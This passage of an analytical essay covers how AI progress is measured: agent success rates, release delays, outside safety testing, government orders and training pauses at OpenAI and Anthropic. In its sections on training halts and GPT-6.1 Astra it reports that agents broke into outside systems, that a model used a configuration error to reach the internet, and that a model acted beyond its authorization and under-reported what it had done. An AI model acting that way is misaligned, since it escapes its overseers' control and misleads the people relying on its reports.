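The success rate also varies greatly by kind of work. OpenAI puts it at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. Researchers interviewed for the report complained of "AI slop". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

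Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks these data discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), he calculated the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. His results were about nine minutes for Google, which had published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment because some agents fail when a request is ambiguous or impossible, or when their tools break.

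Naam then compared these lengths with benchmark-based estimates, which convert ECI scores into 80% time horizons using the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling. The estimates were 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google, which implies roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google. He argues that METR and the forecasters had no data from real work, and that benchmarks favour neat tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, but he doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. He also says the gap is growing, because his 80% figure for OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark estimates did.

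### How much of the gap is real?

Part of the difference comes from how METR defines task length. METR times people who have the right general skills but don't know the particular project, while a researcher at OpenAI works with familiar code. Naam notes that METR estimated someone with that familiarity could be up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold difference applied, the gaps would shrink to factors of about 3 and 4, which AI would close in seven or eight months at one doubling every four months. Ten is the upper end of the estimate, though, and Naam had already acknowledged in a September essay that the two kinds of task were not directly comparable.

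Failed requests that no model could have completed account for less. A rough calculation shows how much they matter. It applies METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two bands and treats them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

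If 10% of requests were impossible, the October task length at 80% success would double from 16 minutes to 32. For it to reach nine hours, nearly two thirds of requests would have to be impossible. So Naam is right that the tasks AI completes reliably at OpenAI are much shorter than its benchmark scores suggest, even if the size of the gap is uncertain.

The 80% row is less reliable than the 50% row because it extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data. Its match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, since he adjusted his figure upwards. But the growth rate in the table depends heavily on the success rate one chooses. Task length doubled about every five months at 50%, close to the four months that others have estimated for METR's benchmark, but hardly grew at 80%.

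The difference arises because success now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. Agents became much better at long tasks but kept failing a share of short ones. Naam likewise found in his September essay that OpenAI's models completed only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Impossible requests may explain some of these failures. If they made up 10% of all requests throughout, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time would have grown 1.6-fold instead of 1.3-fold.

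The gap grows in these figures, but they compare estimates for real tasks with a prediction from a rule of thumb. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By the rule of thumb, seven months at that rate should have lengthened the 80% time horizon about 3.8-fold, much more than either estimate for real tasks. But nobody has confirmed the rule for the strongest models, so the gap could be growing because progress at work lags behind progress on benchmarks, because the rule now predicts horizons that are too long, or both. Only OpenAI's data show a growing gap, since Google has published data for just one period.

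The tasks have changed too. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level work as the year went on. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because a two-hour task can be routine or very difficult. Suppose 70% of requests are to watch over training runs and 30% are to write code for running models. At OpenAI's success rates for those two kinds of work, agents would complete 63% of requests. If researchers grew more ambitious and the shares became 40% and 60%, the success rate would fall to 47% without the agents getting any worse.

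The change could also exaggerate the agents' improvement. As The Rundown AI points out, researchers may have learned which tasks to give them, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what its staff delegate may explain some of the improvement. Its figures can't show which effect was larger. To find out, OpenAI could keep a fixed sample of requests from March, with the code as it stood then, and run each new model on it.

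An 80% success rate is also a strict standard for work that someone will check anyway. If a task would take a researcher three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, trying the agent first saves an average of 21 minutes when it succeeds 23% of the time and 63 minutes when it succeeds 46% of the time. The saving triples while the success rate is still far below 80%. But the saving can disappear if mistakes are hard to spot, because checking takes longer and some mistakes get through.

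Naam is right that AI does not yet reliably complete real research tasks lasting hours, so none of this vindicates the forecasts he criticises. But his evidence concerns how far AI has got and how its pace compares with predictions, not whether progress has slowed. On the same company's figures, agents' success rate doubled in seven months on tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled on longer ones. Changes in the choice of tasks may explain some of that increase, but the figures do not show that progress has stalled.

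### Work without a clear answer

OpenAI's September analysis included only requests for which it could establish whether the agent had succeeded. Much research has no outcome that can be checked in this way. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team based at Princeton University asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them, and those researchers reviewed the papers that the agents wrote.

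The authors rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. They also stopped with more than half of their budget for using the models unspent, although they could see how much was left. When automated reviews pointed out many of the problems that the experts later raised, the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments.

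The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so blind reviewers might have judged the papers less harshly. But the agents' logs show failures of judgement that do not depend on the reviewers' taste. METR's November results support this, since models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

Two rejected papers show how capable the agents were in mid-2026, but not how fast they were improving. To measure the rate of improvement, the Princeton team would have to give the same questions to older and newer models. It would also have to grade the papers on a finer scale than accept or reject, because agents could improve a lot before an expert accepted one of their papers.

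## Why are models released late, or not at all?

The results described so far come almost entirely from models that developers had released or were about to release. Technical trouble sometimes keeps an expected model from appearing, but in 2026 the leading developers also held back models that worked, and OpenAI twice stopped training for reasons unrelated to how well its models were improving. Outsiders have no scores for a model that doesn't appear, and many of them assume the cause is technical.

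### Finished models that wait

Some delay between training and release is normal. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pre-training in August 2022 and released the model about seven months later, in March 2023. Part of that time went into post-training, so the delay after the model was finished was shorter. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. That implies a delay of two to five months if he meant the June 2024 version, or six to nine months if he meant the October 2024 update.

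In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Acharya and Delaney note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that GPT-5 came out in August, while the olympiad model was to stay unreleased for months. Anyone who judged OpenAI's mathematical ability by GPT-5 therefore underestimated it. This was a release lag but not necessarily a release delay, because a wait of some months was already common.

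Anthropic published the internal and external release dates of Claude Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, explains that early signs in training pointed to very strong capabilities. The company therefore, for the first time, spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model but offered it only to partners that maintain important software, and only for security work. The main reason it gave was the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

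Anthropic did not release a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, to the public until 9 June, 15 weeks after its staff began using Mythos Preview. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in late April, scored about as high on the ECI as outside estimates for Mythos. By that broad measure, the public was about two months behind Anthropic's staff. The gap may have lasted longer in computer security. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes that model, first available to selected partners on 26 June, as competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws.

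A model can also be public for some uses and restricted for others. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, on the same day. It added safeguards to Fable 5 that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and computer security, and gave Mythos 5, without the relevant safeguards, to a small number of partners. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A low score for Fable 5 on security problems could therefore reflect the safeguards or the older model.

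GPT-6 Astra reached the public in a similar way. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. At that level, a model with suitable tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get the model first, on 3 September, and paying users "in the coming days". The strongest security capabilities remained limited to a small group of testers.

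Twenty-seven days passed between OpenAI's warning and the first release, but nobody outside the company can say how much of that time was delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the intended release date was unclear. OpenAI also slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, so it may have spent some of the time finishing the model.

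A shortage of computing power can also delay a release, because a company needs chips to answer customers' questions as well as to train models. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it first offered the model only on its most expensive subscription. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had run out of graphics chips. In June 2026, OpenAI planned to release a much faster version of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, but only to selected customers until it had more capacity. Such shortages usually affect who gets a model first or how much they can use it.

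Commercial timing is harder to document, because companies rarely admit to holding back a finished product for a better moment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI may have chosen the date to compete for attention, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that.

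### How long does outside testing take?

Many developers let outside organisations test a model before release. The known testing periods are mostly short, although people often cite safety testing as a reason for long waits. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and checked some by hand. The table gives a selection. SecureBio is an organisation that tests for biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body.

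| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
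| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The earlier GPT-4o is an exception. Outside experts began testing versions of it in early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch, though OpenAI was still training it. Companies have not published testing periods for many other models, so the models in the table may not be typical.

Testing that takes one to three weeks cannot by itself explain a wait of several months. It may not add to the wait at all, since a company can prepare a launch while others test the model. Testing causes a longer delay mainly when it finds a problem, or when a company has to build new safeguards, as OpenAI did for Astra.

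The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 working days of testing as appropriate for most serious risks. METR had about that long with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release, but the other testers in the table had much less time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

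### Government orders

The US government interrupted one release in June 2026 and restricted another. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government placed both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which limit who may receive a technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

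The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that weaker models on the market could find the same software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company had trained a better filter, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The dates imply an interruption of 19 days, which Bove (2026) rounds down in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the government's action the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

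The suspension removed a model that people were already using, so the best publicly available model got worse for a time, although the technology had not changed. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that the order may also have delayed use inside Anthropic but did not delay development. A delay in internal use is plausible because the order covered some of the company's staff.

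OpenAI had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the same government's request. On 26 June it opened the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. The Next Web (2026) reported that officials approved access customer by customer and that no American company had previously launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI objected to making this the usual procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol reached general customers in July, so the restriction lasted at most about five weeks.

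### Europe's missing products

Some models come out on time in the United States and later elsewhere. OpenAI left out the EU and the UK when it launched the video generator Sora in late 2024. Fortune (2025) blamed European regulation for this and for delays to products from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the US. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

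The research organisation then used public sources to look for the main cause in each of 68 cases. (A model that was late in both places appears to count as two cases, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26.) It attributed 56 cases, or 82%, mainly to regulation, especially data-protection rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face greater obstacles than text models. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready.

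GovAI calls these attributions tentative, and a company that publicly blames regulation may also have had commercial reasons to launch elsewhere first. But even if regulation caused every delay, the delays would be weak evidence about progress at the frontier. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the ECI. The EU waited once, when Anthropic took 71 days to offer Claude 3 Opus there in its web application, though European developers could use it through Anthropic's API from the start.

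Regional delays also became less common, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed releases. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, so the study can't show how enforcement will affect releases.

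### Models that fell short

Unlike a release delay, a capability delay makes even the developer's staff wait. The best-known example is Orion, the OpenAI model that reportedly disappointed its makers in late 2024. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 scored four or five points lower on the ECI than o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

OpenAI improved on GPT-4 in different ways for the two models, using a larger pre-training run for GPT-4.5 and adding training in reasoning for o1. Booth reports that people inside OpenAI called o1-preview "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggests that its underlying model was no larger than existing ones. So progress from larger pre-training disappointed the company, while the first reasoning models raised the frontier unusually fast.

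OpenAI may have expected too much of Orion. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI told Booth that a model trained with 100 times GPT-4's compute, the same increase as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, might need a million graphics chips. No known cluster was that large, and Elon Musk's new supercomputer in Memphis had 100,000. Ege Erdil, also of Epoch, pointed to a shortage of high-quality data for reasoning and mathematics. These limits would explain why the next large improvement took longer than people had hoped, even if making models larger still improved them.

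Most public evidence about Orion came from unnamed insiders, and many who commented on it had something at stake. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, said that gains from larger models had levelled off, but his new company had less computing power than its rivals. Anthropic said it saw no departure from the scaling laws, but it depended on investors who believed in them. GPT-4.5's scores are better evidence than either statement. They show that the model did not lead at release, but not how large an improvement OpenAI had planned.

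Meta had similar trouble with Llama 4 Behemoth, which it previewed in April 2025 while still training it. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release until at least autumn because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. The delay did not hold back the frontier, since OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 set new ECI records in June and August.

Other missing models from the same period, such as the updates to Anthropic's Opus and Google's Gemini Ultra, are harder to classify. The companies may have found larger models disappointing, or decided that smaller ones were cheaper to improve and run.

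### Halts in training

During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company immediately paused research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

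OpenAI wanted time to secure its research systems and monitor more of what models did in them. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that a large run restarted on 28 August. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued in the meantime, according to Fortune (2026).

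OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI let agents try to escape from its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found.

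According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI did not disclose until 23 October that training had resumed. For three weeks, people who relied on its public statements could have believed that training was still halted.

Anthropic's halts were partly a reaction to incidents and partly planned in advance. In a post of 31 August 2026, it said it had stopped outside security evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks and tools with which a model practises) for several weeks. Anthropic also moved early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company wanted six more weeks to move technical staff to safety work and build computer systems to better protect its models from theft.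 Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no particular security or safety risk had prompted it.

| Company | What stopped | Length | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks | By 18 August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Not published | 28 August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal running of frontier models | 11 days | 1 October 2026 |
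| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | No date published |
| Anthropic | Early training of its next model | 6 weeks | Planned for January 2027 |

Halts this short would barely affect a capability index. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year and a halt stops all progress, a two-week halt sets the index back about 0.6 points, an 11-day halt about 0.5 and a six-week halt about 1.7. Each loss is smaller than the uncertainty in a typical model's score. The true loss could be smaller, because other research continued, or larger, if a halt disrupted work that took time to restart.

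New safeguards can keep slowing a company after the halt ends. OpenAI wrote that stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August many experiments with Astra were still waiting to move to safer systems. It also estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed amount of computing power, a company can therefore do about a sixth less of the monitored work. Anthropic's new rules also require it to wait 14 days before using each newly trained model to do research on future models.

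### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Bloomberg quotes the company as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

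GPT-6.1 Astra existed and could do difficult work, so by this measure its absence was a release delay. But customers who give an agent a long task also need it to stay within the limits they set. If staying within limits counts as part of the capability, OpenAI had not yet achieved what it planned, and the delay was partly a capability delay. An evaluator could measure the two abilities separately by scoring the model twice on the same tasks, first counting every finished task as a success and then counting those with unauthorised actions as failures. A large gain over GPT-6 Astra on the first score and none on the second would mean the model had become better at finishing tasks but no more useful for such work.

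The September training pause explains little of the wait that followed. Training resumed three days after OpenAI confirmed its decision, but GPT-6.2 Astra was not released until 17 November, seven weeks after the decision. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 under that name, so it is more accurate to call GPT-6.1 a cancelled release and to count the delay as the time customers waited for a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

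Other models may not reach the public at all. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some of their companies' unreleased models were more capable than any on the market but harder to control. The companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal or to stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had decided to do so for the whole next generation. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, and wrote that setbacks in launching models to customers and to its own staff had caused "costly delays".

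## How can an outsider tell a late release from a slower gain in capability?

A late release and a slower gain in capability look alike at first, but they differ in the dates on record and in what happens after the wait ends.

### How a growing lag bends the public curve

The simple model below comes from no published source. Let *C*(*t*) be the best capability in existence at time *t*, and let *L*(*t*) be the release lag, measured as the age of the best capability that the public can use. The public then sees

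*D*(*t*) = *C*(*t* − *L*(*t*))

With a lag of four months, customers have today what developers had four months ago. The rate of progress that the public sees is the derivative:

*D*′(*t*) = *C*′(*t* − *L*(*t*)) × (1 − *L*′(*t*))

Here *C*′ is the underlying rate of progress, and *L*′ is how fast the lag is growing. Suppose capability rises by 15 ECI points every year while the lag changes as follows:

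| Year | Release lag | Gain the public sees | Points lost to the longer lag by year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steady at 2 months | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | Grows from 2 to 6 months | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | Steady at 6 months | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | Shrinks from 6 to 2 months | 20 | 0 |

In year 2 the lag grows by four months, so *L*′ is 4/12, or 1/3, and the public rate is 15 × 2/3, or 10 points a year. Progress seems to have slowed by a third, although capability inside the companies is still growing by 15 points a year. Once the lag stops growing, the public rate returns to 15, but released models stay 5 points below where they would have been if the lag had not grown.

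A release lag therefore slows the public curve only while the lag is growing. To hold the public rate at 10 points for three years, the lag would have to reach 14 months, which makes late releases an unlikely explanation for a slowdown that lasts for years.

Year 4 shows the opposite error. A shrinking lag makes progress look faster than it is, and can even hide a slowdown. If the underlying rate fell from 15 points a year to 9 at the start of that year, the public would still see a gain of 15 points, because the year's releases would include half a year of progress made at the old rate.

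Some of the apparent acceleration when reasoning models arrived could have come from companies releasing models sooner. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months and that competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after training. Suppose the best public capability was ten months old in September 2024, when the first o1 models came out, and two months old when GPT-5 followed eleven months later. Customers would then have received 19 months of progress in 11. Epoch AI's scores rose by 14.8 points a year over that period, but the underlying rate would have been only 8 or 9. This is an extreme case, since Buck dates the secret from November 2023, when OpenAI's system was probably much weaker than o1.

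Even a constant lag between development and release hides changes for a while. If the underlying rate of progress doubled from 15 points a year to 30 and the lag stayed at four months, the rate measured from public releases would not change for four months. By then, public models would be 10 points behind developers' internal models instead of 5.

Real releases are also irregular. Suppose a developer finishes a model every two months, each 2.5 points better than the last, but holds some of them longer than others:

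| Model | Score | Finished in month | Released in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 152.5 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 155 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 157.5 | 6 | 8 |

The public record does not change for five months, then rises by 5 points in month 7 and by 2.5 in month 8, when model B comes out already out of date. Between releases, the best public model gets one day older each day, so *L*′ in the formula is 1 and the public rate is zero. An analyst would see a stall in month 6 and a surge in month 8. Measured from model A to model D, however, the public rate is exactly 15 points a year, because both models were released after a two-month wait.

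### What each explanation predicts

An outsider usually knows neither *C* nor *L*, but several kinds of evidence bear on them. The table shows what to expect if only one explanation is true.

| Evidence | Release delay | Capability delay | Development pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores plotted by the date training ended | The old trend continues | The trend bends downwards | The trend stops for the length of the pause, then resumes |
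| Dates of internal use and testing | A long gap before release | A normal gap, but internal use itself starts late | A normal gap, with a break in training that matches the announced halt |
| Outside tests of unreleased models | Scores well above the best public model | Scores close to the best public model | Scores close to the best public model during a long halt |
| Competitions | Unreleased models keep setting records | Few new records | Few new records until training resumes |
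| Rivals' releases | Rivals keep improving and may match the missing model | Rivals slow down too, if they face the same obstacle | Rivals keep improving unless they also pause |
| Releases after the wait | A gain, then a newer model soon afterwards | A gain that is small for the length of the wait | A gain that falls short by the length of the pause |
| Developer's statements | A named model and a reason for holding it | Vague dates or a lowered target | Dates for the halt and the restart |

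More than one explanation can be true at once, and some lead to similar predictions. A pause and a capability delay, for example, both lower the curve of scores by training date, so an outsider needs to know when the company stopped and restarted work to tell them apart.

### Dates

The most direct method is to plot models by the date their training ended, which removes the release lag, but outsiders seldom have those dates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives them for three unreleased models, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. These dates became public only because METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

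For other models, the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains nothing, can limit how long the release could have been delayed. According to *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, Astra's cutoff is 30 April 2026. Training cannot have finished before then, so Astra had existed for at most about 18 weeks when OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September. The delay could be much shorter, since training may continue for months after the date of the newest data.

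An analyst also has to use the same kind of date for every model. Epoch AI's data lists both a publication date and a release date. For o3, these are 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and 16 April 2025. From o3's release to GPT-5's, the ECI rose by 2.7 points in 113 days, or about 9 points a year. Counting from o3's announcement to GPT-5's release instead lowers the rate to about 4 points a year. OpenAI may also have improved o3 between the two dates, so the April score may not describe the December model.

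System cards sometimes give the date when staff began using a model. For Claude Mythos Preview, that was 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* converts the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings of the 50% time horizon. This works out to one doubling every three weeks between the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February and the announcement of Mythos, or one every week if the count stops at 24 February.

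The one-week figure is certainly wrong. It compares one model's internal release date with another's public release date, and Opus 4.6 also appears to have been used internally before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Anthropic also says that staff first received an early version of Mythos, while most scores in the system card come from the final version, so the capability those scores measure may not have existed in February.

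Such documents usually appear too late to settle an argument about a missing model. METR's *Updates* page dates the summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation to 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI opened that model to its first partners. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticises companies for developing models in secret and announcing them only on release.

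### Tests and competitions

An outside test is better evidence than a company's own score, particularly if the testers also run a public model on the same task. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an outside partner gave it a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution. Mythos found four of the solution's five key insights, and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers had too little time for many of the experiments the task needed, so the result is a lower bound. The task was also unusually easy to check, so the gain may not carry over to messier research.

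Outside testers depend on the companies for access. METR's *Featured Research* page says that METR takes no payment for this work, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free use of their models. A company can decide which models outsiders see and for how long, so a lack of outside tests is only weak evidence that no strong unreleased model exists.

Competition results show that a capability existed by a known date, on problems that nobody could have put in the training data. OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 mathematical olympiad was good evidence that the company had something better at mathematics than GPT-5. But such results cover a narrow field, companies can stay silent about bad ones, and a system built for a contest may be far from a usable product. The results are also hard to place on a general scale. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician,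 dated May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no ECI score.

### Rivals and later releases

If one company has a technical problem or its own reasons for waiting, its rivals should keep improving. Open-weight models are a useful comparison because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI estimates that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 ECI points since January 2026. If the companies with closed models released nothing for four months while open-weight models kept gaining 15 points a year, the gap would shrink to 3 points. If an obstacle were slowing everyone equally, the gap would stay roughly the same.

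The comparison is weaker than it looks, because developers learn from one another's models. Buck thinks that companies trained open-weight models partly on the output of closed ones (distillation), so holding back closed models could slow open-weight models too. A government can also delay several companies at once. If a rival releases a model as capable as the one a company was expected to release, that shows the capability was within reach, but the company itself may not have reached it.

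An outsider who looks at a company's other models can also miss a jump in capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. A reader commenting on *Over eight months of progress in two* pointed out that Opus 4.7 had continued Anthropic's old trend, so someone following only the public models would have noticed nothing unusual. The same reader suggested that Anthropic might have distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos, in which case the public trend already depended on the hidden model.

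Under the formula, a long wait may not end in a big jump, because a model that has been held back is already old when it comes out. People often expect such a jump, and AI Futures Notes warns that one could leave society unprepared. Suppose capability rises by 15 points a year and the last public model came out two months after it was finished. Nine months after that release, the company releases a model it has held for six months. The new model was finished only five months after its predecessor, so the public gains 6.25 points. If research had instead slowed to half its old pace and the lag had stayed at two months, the gain would have been similar, at about 5.6 points.

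With an error of 2 points in each score, nobody could tell those two gains apart. Scores over the next few months are more informative. If the company had only been releasing late, it already has newer models, and returning to a two-month lag would add another 5 points at once. If research had slowed, it would have no extra backlog to release and no such jump. But the lack of a jump would not prove that research had slowed, because the company may keep its lag at six months, or safeguards that block some requests may lower the released model's score.

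### What developers say

Sam Altman said that Astra had taken "some extra time" because of OpenAI's safety and alignment standards and that customers would find it "worth the wait", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. He may well have been right, but he was launching a product, and saying that a model needed special precautions also advertises how powerful it is. Companies also have a reason to impress investors. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share offering ever when METR reported on its progress in November 2026.

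Companies also have reasons to say too little. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that publishing exactly what was speeding up its research would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It would therefore be a mistake to assume that every company statement exaggerates progress.

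Even an honest statement from a developer may not distinguish a late release from a slower gain in capability. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), OpenAI said that before GPT-4's launch it took six months to study the model's safety, assess its risks and carry out "iteration". "Iteration" can include improving the model, so some of that time may have been spent on development.

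Staff can also misjudge their own models. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company checked, each contribution was real but either smaller than staff had thought or different in kind. Anthropic gained nothing commercially by publishing this, which makes it more credible than praise. Staff surveys have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed the one Anthropic cited in its February risk report and judged that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

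A company's silence used to suggest that it had nothing new to show, because companies like to boast. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* listed boasting, leaks and the need to earn money as pressures that bring capabilities into the open. Yet of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep such models internal, their silence will become weaker evidence that they have nothing to show.

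### A clear case and an ambiguous one

Claude Mythos Preview was a release delay by almost every test in the table, and that conclusion does not depend on Anthropic's explanation for the wait. Anthropic staff were using the model 15 weeks before the public got a comparable one, and both METR and Epoch AI tested it before the announcement. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the trend up to Mythos was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as before, depending on which earlier model the company took as the turning point. Anthropic warns that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos precisely, but a capability delay would have put the model below the old trend, and none of the estimates did. OpenAI then released a model with a similar ECI score within weeks, so that level of capability was clearly achievable.

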